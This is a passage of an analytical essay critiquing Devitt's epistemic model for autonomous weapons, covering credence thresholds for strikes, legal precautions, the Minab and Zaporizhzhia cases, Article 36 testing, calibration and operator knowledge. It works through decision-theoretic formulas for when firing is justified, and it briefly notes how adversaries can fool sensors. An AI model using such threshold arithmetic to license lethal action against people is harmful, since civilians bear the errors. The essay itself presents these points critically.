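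Coherence can hide how uncertain a decision is. Devitt notes the paradox that adding beliefs to a set, even ones that fit together, can make it more likely that the set contains a falsehood. Suppose a strike depends on four beliefs: the man is a fighter, he is still in the house, he hasn't surrendered, and nobody else is inside. If the drone has a credence of 0.95 in each, and the four are independent, its credence that all of them are true should be 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. A threshold of 0.95 for each belief would therefore allow a strike when there is almost a one in five chance that at least one belief is false. Devitt's solution, to require coherence only within limited sets, doesn't help here, because all four beliefs are relevant to the strike.

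As for coordination, the dissertation is about how agents flourish, and the aims it considers are mostly a person's own. A drone has whatever aims its makers and users give it. If those aims don't include sparing civilians, the drone's beliefs could serve them very well without including anything about who else is in the street.

### A substitute for truth

Knowledge also requires truth, which an agent can check only by gathering more evidence. Suppose two drones have the same software and the same evidence, but one is observing a fighter and the other a farmer. Both classify their target as a fighter. The rule "fire only if you know" forbids the strike on the farmer, but nothing inside that drone distinguishes it from the other one. Devitt's table leaves out this case, in which the drone's belief is justified but false.

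Engineers therefore can't program the rule as it stands. They have to replace it with something the machine can check, most obviously a high credence. But if the replacement is only a high credence, the hybrid is just the Bayesian system with a higher credence threshold for lethal tasks, and virtue epistemology adds nothing. The nested models strengthen this suspicion because they consist of credences at every level.

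The best reply is that reflective knowledge requires the machine to check where its credence came from, including whether its sources are independent and whether conditions resemble those in which engineers tested it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone's evidence supports a credence of 0.95 that a man is a fighter if the light, range and clothing are familiar from testing, but only 0.50 if they aren't. If the drone doesn't check the conditions, it will report 0.95. If it checks them and estimates an 80% chance that they are familiar, it will report 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.86. With a threshold of 0.90, it would fire in the first case but not in the second.

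A Bayesian can fairly answer that 0.86 is still only a credence, though a better one. But a reviewer who sees only the credence can't tell whether the machine made these checks. The standard for lethal action should therefore specify the checks as well as the number, and virtue epistemology can help decide which checks to require.

The legal scholar Adil Haque reaches a similar position in *Law and Morality at War* (2017). As *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) explains, Haque argues that an attacker needs decisive evidence. The evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, and it must also be weighty or reliable enough to justify forming a belief rather than suspending judgment. For example, if the only evidence about a man is that an untested camera flagged him as a lawful target, there is no evidence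 against that conclusion, but the flag may still be too weak or unreliable to justify any belief about him.

### Setting the threshold

Devitt asks what threshold of virtue and competence the hybrid would have to reach before an authority released it into combat, but she doesn't answer the question. Decision theory, which she counts among the advantages of the Bayesian approach, can be used to set a threshold for each strike.

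Let p be the credence that the person is a lawful target, B the benefit of a correct strike and H the harm of a wrong one. If holding fire counts as zero, the expected value of firing is p × B − (1 − p) × H. This is positive when:

p > H ÷ (H + B)

The result depends only on how H compares with B.

| Harm of a wrong strike | Credence needed to fire | Wrong strikes per 100 at exactly that credence |
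|---|---|---|
| One ninth of B | 0.10 | 90 |
| Equal to B | 0.50 | 50 |
| 9 times B | 0.90 | 10 |
| 99 times B | 0.99 | 1 |

When two independent sensors of the kind described earlier agree, they give a probability of 95%. That would be enough for a strike if a wrong strike is 9 times as bad as a correct one is good, but not if it is 99 times as bad.

Schmitt and Schauss, who taught the law of war at the US Naval War College, propose a similar comparison. They compare the value of an attack's desired effect times its probability with the value of unintended harm times its probability. The probability of the desired effect depends on whether the attacker has identified the target correctly, whether the weapon kills the target, and how closely the death is connected with the effect. If the weapon is equally likely to kill a fighter or a civilian, and killing a fighter is certain to have the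 desired effect, their comparison reduces to the formula above.

The effect of a strike is often uncertain. An attacker may kill an enemy commander to disrupt communications, only for a deputy to take over. If the death has a 50% chance of causing the disruption, and a wrong strike is 9 times as bad as a successful disruption is good, the required credence rises from 0.90 to about 0.95.

The formula also compares firing only with doing nothing. Even a drone that has passed its threshold may do better to look again before firing, if it can. Suppose its credence is 0.95 and H is 9 times B. Firing now has an expected value of 0.95B − 0.05 × 9B, or 0.50B. The drone could instead wait for another independent sensor, which flags 95% of fighters and 5% of civilians, and fire only if that sensor flags the man too. This plan has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.95B − 0.05 × 0.05 × 9B, or 0.88B. Waiting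 is better unless the delay lowers that value by more than 0.38B, perhaps because the man is about to escape or attack.

### Why the law is not a sum

The phrase "reasonable certainty" comes from US rules of engagement. At the start of combat operations in Afghanistan and Iraq, US forces required positive identification, defined as reasonable certainty that a proposed target was legitimate. Schmitt and Schauss deny that this set a fixed legal threshold, since rules of engagement can be stricter than the law for policy reasons. In 2013, for example, the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones.

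Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52(3) has a similar presumption for objects that normally have a civilian use, such as houses and schools. Schmitt and Schauss reject a literal reading of these rules, which would prohibit an attack whenever there was any doubt, because states have never fought that way and the drafters left the permissible level of doubt unsettled. Under the British manual, the presumption applies only in cases of "substantial doubt" and doesn't override a commander's duty to protect the troops. An expert manual on air and missile warfare refers to doubt that would make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances hold back.

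Schmitt and Schauss think that the more valuable a target is, the more uncertainty the law tolerates. The first row of the table shows this idea taken too far. When the value of a correct strike is 9 times the harm of a wrong one, the formula permits killing a person who is 90% likely to be a civilian. That would make a presumption of civilian status meaningless, and it would fail Haque's test, because the evidence would favor concluding that the person was protected. Schmitt and Schauss warn against using their formulas mechanically, and say that nobody can express the value of an attack's effect mathematically.

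The law also governs how attackers gather evidence. Article 57 requires them to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that this duty covers every stage, from deciding which groups are lawful targets to choosing the features that software uses to recognize their members. He discusses systems that propose targets to people, but a weapon that finds its own targets would need such features too.

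These features are often only signs of what makes someone a target. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to an army, and a uniform is usually good evidence that they do. When fighters don't wear uniforms, software has to combine many weaker signs. In an example of Wolf's, 99% of the people who show every sign are targets, but only half of all targets show every sign. If a commander accepts people who show 90% of the signs, the software finds more fighters but also wrongly selects more civilians. Wolf accepts that commanders may consider the military disadvantages of a precaution when deciding whether it is feasible, so the law involves some weighing. But they must still make feasible checks even when their credence is high.

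In February 2026, during the US-Israeli operation against Iran, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 156 people, most of them children. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that a US inquiry found that targeting data still marked the school as part of a neighboring military compound, although the two had been separate for years. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the attack was likely a war crime because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The planners may have been very confident, but their information was out of date, which is the kind of defect that a check on the source should catch.

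### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Once it got close, it chose its own exact target, most likely propane tanks. It crashed into a wall and exploded while navigating toward the station.

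The evidence that no human was flying it comes from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. They found small Nvidia computers and no antennas in drones that had struck the city. They also said they had read unencrypted terrain images, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code showing what kinds of objects it was trained to attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same reporting, adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six and that none was transmitting radio signals. Times reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The case for autonomy is strong, but it rests largely on one side's account of the wreckage.

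Recognizing a propane tank would have been only a small part of establishing that the drone could lawfully attack it. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. A picture of a propane tank at a gas station doesn't establish either. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets likely amounts to a war crime. Local air defense officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming at civilian objects in its tests of these drones. If so, the people who sent this one made the worst mistake, or committed the crime, before it took off.

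Even if the tanks had been a lawful target, the attacker would have had to consider who was nearby. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. A classifier could identify every tank correctly and still provide no information about a student running past. The threshold formula has the same limitation if p is only the probability that the machine has identified the target correctly.

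The three deaths also show a problem with Devitt's switch. Her hybrid navigates on credences because navigation is low-risk, and it moves to the stricter standard when it targets someone. But these people died because the drone hit a wall while navigating, not because it mistook them for a target. Flying an explosive through a city is dangerous however the designer classifies the task. Devitt lets her supply vehicle act on credence because it works in a constrained environment where harmful collisions are very unlikely. A designer applying that test to an armed drone would have to set a higher requirement for navigation wherever a crash could kill someone, and give the drone a safe way to abandon the flight when it couldn't meet that requirement.

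## What legal reviewers and human operators need to know

A strict standard for lethal action has little use unless someone can check whether a weapon meets it. Devitt argues that models of knowledge can make Article 36 reviews "systematic, expedient, and evaluable", and that the people in control of a weapon need knowledge that is "safe, not lucky".

### What a reviewer could measure

Devitt thinks a legal reviewer has to assess know-how, meaning whether the weapon can act lawfully. She doesn't list the tests a reviewer should require, but her theories suggest four. A team could test how often the weapon makes mistakes in each setting, whether its credences match the facts, how it behaves when someone tries to deceive it, and whether it reports its uncertainty.

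Showing that a weapon's error rate is low enough takes many trials. Suppose a state will accept a weapon that mistakes at most 1% of civilians for fighters. A weapon with exactly that error rate has about a 5% chance of completing 299 trials with civilians without a mistake. So even if the weapon makes no mistakes in testing, the team needs 299 of these trials to be 95% confident that it meets the limit. For a limit of 0.1%, the team needs almost 3,000.

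Those figures are for a single setting. If light, weather, range, clothing and carried objects each come in four kinds, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations, and testing all of them to the 1% limit would take about 306,000 trials. The team can skip combinations that make no difference, but only if it knows which ones those are, which is the generality problem again. Simulation makes that many trials practical, but someone must then check whether the weapon misidentifies a simulated hoe as often as a real one. It is hard to see how a theory of knowledge would make a review both systematic and quick.

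The Bayesian test of a system is whether it is well calibrated, meaning that when it reports a credence of 0.95, it is right about 95% of the time. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) gives the example of a ground vehicle whose sensor reports 95% confidence that the object ahead is an enemy truck. This number measures how well the object fits the software's model, and the model may not match the world. In fog, the software might classify every vehicle as a truck.

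An average can hide this problem. Suppose the sensor reports 95% confidence 1,000 times. In clear weather, 882 of 900 reports are right, and in fog, 68 of 100 are. Overall, 950 are right, so the calibration looks perfect, yet almost a third of the reports in fog are wrong.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. Software that is well calibrated on a test range where half the vehicles are enemy trucks will overestimate the chance that a vehicle is an enemy truck in a town where few are. Good calibration also doesn't make a system useful. If 5% of the people at a site were fighters, software that gave everyone there a credence of 0.05 of being a fighter would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't distinguish the fighters from everyone else.

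Ordinary trials reveal little about how a weapon will perform against an enemy who is looking for its mistakes. If one disguise in 200 fools the weapon, the test team will record a failure rate of 0.5%, but an enemy who finds that disguise can use it every time. A review should therefore report the worst result as well as the average, and how hard the team tried to produce it. However many tricks the team tries, the enemy may think of another. Devitt imagines an adversary who fools the truck sensor with cardboard cutouts of wheels. She also warns that a creative adversary could plant false information in several types of data at once, which would defeat the usual remedy of combining sources.

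A single number often isn't enough to convey uncertainty. Software that was right in 9 of 10 trials and software that was right in 900 of 1,000 both have a 90% success rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 99.7% for the first and from about 88% to 92% for the second. Devitt suggests giving commanders a range because its width shows how much is known. She adds that people dislike ambiguity and may take longer to decide when they see it, although researchers have found that practice with uncertain information can speed them up.

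### When the weapon or its surroundings change

Devitt wants states to determine whether a weapon is lawful before they develop or acquire it, but she also favors systems that learn and adapt through experience. These aims conflict because a weapon that learns after its legal review may no longer have the skills or faults that the reviewers recorded.

Wood and Hamilton (2026) explain in *Winning by the Rules* that armies will want to retrain their weapons because models perform better in the field when they are retrained on current data from the theater of war. But small changes to the data can change a model's behavior in significant ways that are hard to understand, and testing one version can take longer than building the next. If review begins only when a weapon is ready to deploy, a defect may force engineers to redo every version they have built on the defective one.

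One proposal is for militaries to place legal and operational advisers inside defense firms, so that review runs alongside development. This should catch some defects early. But the firms would decide whether to take the advice, so someone independent would still have to judge the finished weapon. Advice also can't replace trials. After each retraining, the team would have to repeat the 299 trials for every setting the retraining might have affected.

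Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, who edited a special issue of the *Australian Army Journal* on military AI, likewise want assurance at every stage from research and design to use. In that issue, Damian Copeland writes about Article 36 reviews across this life cycle, and Manoj Harjani writes about testing. Copeland earlier worked with Devitt on a chapter about Australia's governance of military AI.

Repeated reviews would also give other states more to ask about. Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) argues that reviews can build confidence between states if governments share how and when they conduct them and which standards they apply, even without revealing the results. Devitt's measures would suit this kind of disclosure. For example, a government could announce that it tests calibration separately in fog without revealing how its weapon performed there. Other states could then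 evaluate the testing method, but not the weapon itself.

Conditions that nobody has tested are a harder problem. In Devitt's hybrid, the switch to reflective knowledge before a lethal act should help, because the drone would detect that it was somewhere unfamiliar. Devitt later acknowledges that this may be difficult, noting that people have likened it to the frame problem in cognitive science (working out which of countless facts are relevant) and that no computer may be able to solve it. A test team can get partial evidence by keeping some conditions from the developers. If the weapon was developed without exposure to snow, the team can test it in snow and count how often it reports that something is wrong. A good result would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the weapon could recognize other unfamiliar conditions, such as a flood.

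### What "predictable" would have to mean

Devitt writes that passing an Article 36 review depends partly on whether the weapon acts in a "predictable, reliable, and explainable" manner. She doesn't define predictability, and states haven't defined it either. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons has repeatedly considered requiring such weapons to be "adequately predictable" but has failed to agree, according to legal scholar Rain Liivoja's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

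Liivoja sees two advantages in the predictability standard: it has a basis in existing IHL, and engineers can assess it. But he also finds it vague and hard to separate from reliability and explainability, and its criteria are difficult to set in advance. Armies also want to be unpredictable to their enemies. He concludes that any future agreement should state what predictability requires.

He also distinguishes technical from operational predictability. Roughly, a weapon is technically predictable if it performs as it did in testing, and operationally predictable if its users can foresee what it will do on a particular mission. A drone could match the error rate in its test report even though its operator could not foresee which people it would misidentify on a given mission. Devitt's measures mostly concern technical predictability. They could still give an agreement some concrete terms,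 such as a requirement that a state specify the settings in which it measured a weapon's error rate and use the weapon only in those settings.

Predictability isn't enough by itself, because a weapon that always mistook a hoe for a rifle would be entirely predictable. Operators who knew about the fault could keep the weapon away from farms, but if they didn't know, it could attack farmers.

### The weapon and its user

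The results also depend on who is using the weapon. Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that a weapon's reliability should be judged for a particular task and a particular user, and that critics are wrong to judge the system alone. On this view, the right comparison is between people with conventional weapons and people with autonomous ones.

The example of the 40,000 people at a site shows how much the operator can matter. One sensor flagged 1,900 fighters and 1,900 civilians. Suppose an operator has to approve each flag. One operator approves 98% of the correct flags and 95% of the wrong ones. Another, who has a separate source of information, approves 90% of the correct flags but only 10% of the wrong ones.

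| Operator | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Probability that an approved person is a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,900 | 1,900 | 50% |
| Approves nearly everything | 1,862 | 1,805 | 51% |
| Questions the flags | 1,710 | 190 | 90% |

Both operators are "in the loop", but only one adds much knowledge. A reviewer who only tested the sensor, or only confirmed that a human had to press the button, would miss the difference. Wood's argument therefore makes a review longer, because the team has to test the weapon with the people who will use it, when they are as tired and hurried as they will be in war.

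His comparison leaves out how often people will use the weapon. If 2% of strikes with a conventional weapon wrongly hit civilians, 100 strikes will include two such mistakes. An autonomous weapon might halve the error rate, but if it makes strikes so cheap that the army carries out 1,000, there will be ten mistakes and more civilians will die.

### Operators who can't question the machine

Devitt asks for knowledge that is "safe, not lucky" but doesn't explain "safe". Philosophers usually call a belief safe if it could not easily have been false. This standard is easier to meet than Nozick's sensitivity condition, under which a soldier could not know that a man was a farmer wherever insurgents dress as farmers. If such insurgents are very rare and none are nearby, a soldier who believes the man is a farmer could not easily have been wrong, so her belief is safe.

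The same test applies to operators' beliefs about their weapons. Suppose an operator uses a drone in a town, although its makers tested it only in open country, and it works. She believed it would work there and was right, but only by luck, because a few market stalls or a different style of dress might have made it fail.

Devitt (2022), in a paper on "bad, mad and cooked apples", considers what an operator must know to be responsible for a decision. Bad apples do wrong deliberately, and mad apples have lost the ability to judge. Cooked apples are good soldiers whom the military has put in an impossible position, for instance by having them approve decisions that a machine has in effect already made. She holds that people who are misinformed or uninformed aren't morally blameworthy, unless they kept themselves from learning what they needed to know. For example, an operator isn't to blame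 for using a weapon in fog if the manual didn't mention fog, but can be if they never opened the manual.

Devitt goes further and argues that operators who can't critically engage with a system's outputs aren't informed enough to be responsible, whatever their formal role. Her example is a model that developers trained during the Covid-19 pandemic on scans of patients, some of whom had been standing and some lying down. The patients lying down were more likely to be seriously ill, so the model learned to predict risk from a patient's position. This mistake would have been fairly obvious to a doctor who knew how the model arrived at its risk score, but a doctor who saw only the score would have had little chance of spotting it.

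The death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018 shows how an operator can lack knowledge even when the evidence is in plain view. Herzberg was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona when an experimental Uber car hit her. As Devitt recounts, the car's software kept reclassifying her. It classified her as "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before the impact and as "other" at 1.5 seconds, but it sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before. The operator had been on her phone and grabbed the wheel far too late. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the year before. It had also made the safety system less sensitive because the warnings distracted drivers.

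For more than two seconds, then, the software's changing labels were a sign that it couldn't identify what was ahead, and nobody told the operator. This seems to support Devitt's demand that machines report uncertainty. But the drivers had stopped believing the earlier warnings, so more reports might not have helped. A reviewer has to check whether the machine gives a warning and measure how operators respond to it.

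Devitt thinks the operator could have prevented the death by watching the road. Uber was not held liable, even though Devitt thinks it expected something unrealistic of the operator. People's attention fades when they only monitor a system. Researchers have known this since the Second World War, when British naval radar operators missed more signals the longer they kept watch.

To find such problems before deployment, Devitt proposes asking operators at which points in a decision they felt capable, when they felt free to apply their own judgment, and when they felt responsible. Their answers could reveal gaps in training, but people who feel capable may not be. Dauntless, the sailor who was certain about the wrong lighthouse, would have reported feeling capable. A test team should also plant wrong labels in an exercise and count how many the operators reject. That would distinguish the two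 operators in the table, who might describe their abilities identically.

### Orders written in advance

Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for decisions that happen too fast for anyone to question at the time, such as firing at an incoming missile, or too slowly for anyone to pay attention throughout, such as those on a vessel crossing an ocean at a few knots. Before deployment, a commander works with lawyers, engineers and other experts in simulations that slow down the fast decisions and speed up the slow ones. The commander then signs a document stating which missions the weapon may carry out, in what conditions and within what limits.

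The commander has to be well informed before signing. Devitt argues that a commander who is given only partial information to serve someone's agenda isn't acting autonomously enough to be morally responsible. A review that reported only average error rates could have this effect even if nobody intended it.

A directive also divides the knowledge needed for a lawful attack between the commander and the weapon. The commander may know that the weapon will attack a vehicle if it is an enemy rocket launcher on an empty road, and that this would be lawful. But only the weapon is there to detect whether the vehicle is a launcher and the road is empty. If it misidentifies a bus as a launcher on an empty road, it will apply the directive and attack the bus, however carefully the commander prepared.

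Devitt takes the idea from advance care directives, in which patients specify the treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. She says these directives have helped some people, including dementia patients, but she also reports a lot of evidence that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. One reason is that a patient's condition can change quickly in ways the patient didn't foresee, and war is at least as hard to predict.

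Devitt replies that designers can limit what an autonomous system does, and that it won't revise or depart from the authorized actions. But the problem with medical directives is that the facts can change after they are written, not that people disobey them, and a machine that sticks to its instructions is more dangerous when that happens. An autonomous weapon following a directive based on the outdated data behind the Minab strike would have made the same mistake.

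Devitt partly addresses this by having the system compare what it senses with the information in the directive and identify any differences. The directive could also expire after a set time and require the weapon to withdraw if it found a difference. But the weapon can identify only the kinds of difference that someone has trained it to look for. It might sense a new wall around the school but not classify it as important.

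### Whether to build the weapon at all

This advice could make it harder to ask whether states should build such weapons at all, because reviewers may treat a failed test as a fault to fix. If a drone mistakes hoes for rifles, engineers train it on more pictures of hoes, and reviewers move on to the next fault. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose position Devitt describes, instead wants a ban on autonomous weapons that select people as targets and use force against them, which would apply however low the weapons' error rates were.

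Devitt can answer that she takes no side in her chapter, and that in her later paper she says a weapon should have a directive if its use in a particular case is justified. This shows that she isn't arguing for the weapons, but the worry about where reviewers direct their attention remains.

Measurement can also give a state a reason to reject a weapon. If every version of the weapon fails against a cheap disguise, or if operators approve nearly all the wrong labels that testers plant, reviewers have evidence against it that they would otherwise lack. But this depends on the state setting the pass mark before it sees the results and accepting that some weapons may never reach it. Devitt doesn't propose a pass mark, so the governments that want the weapons are left to set it.
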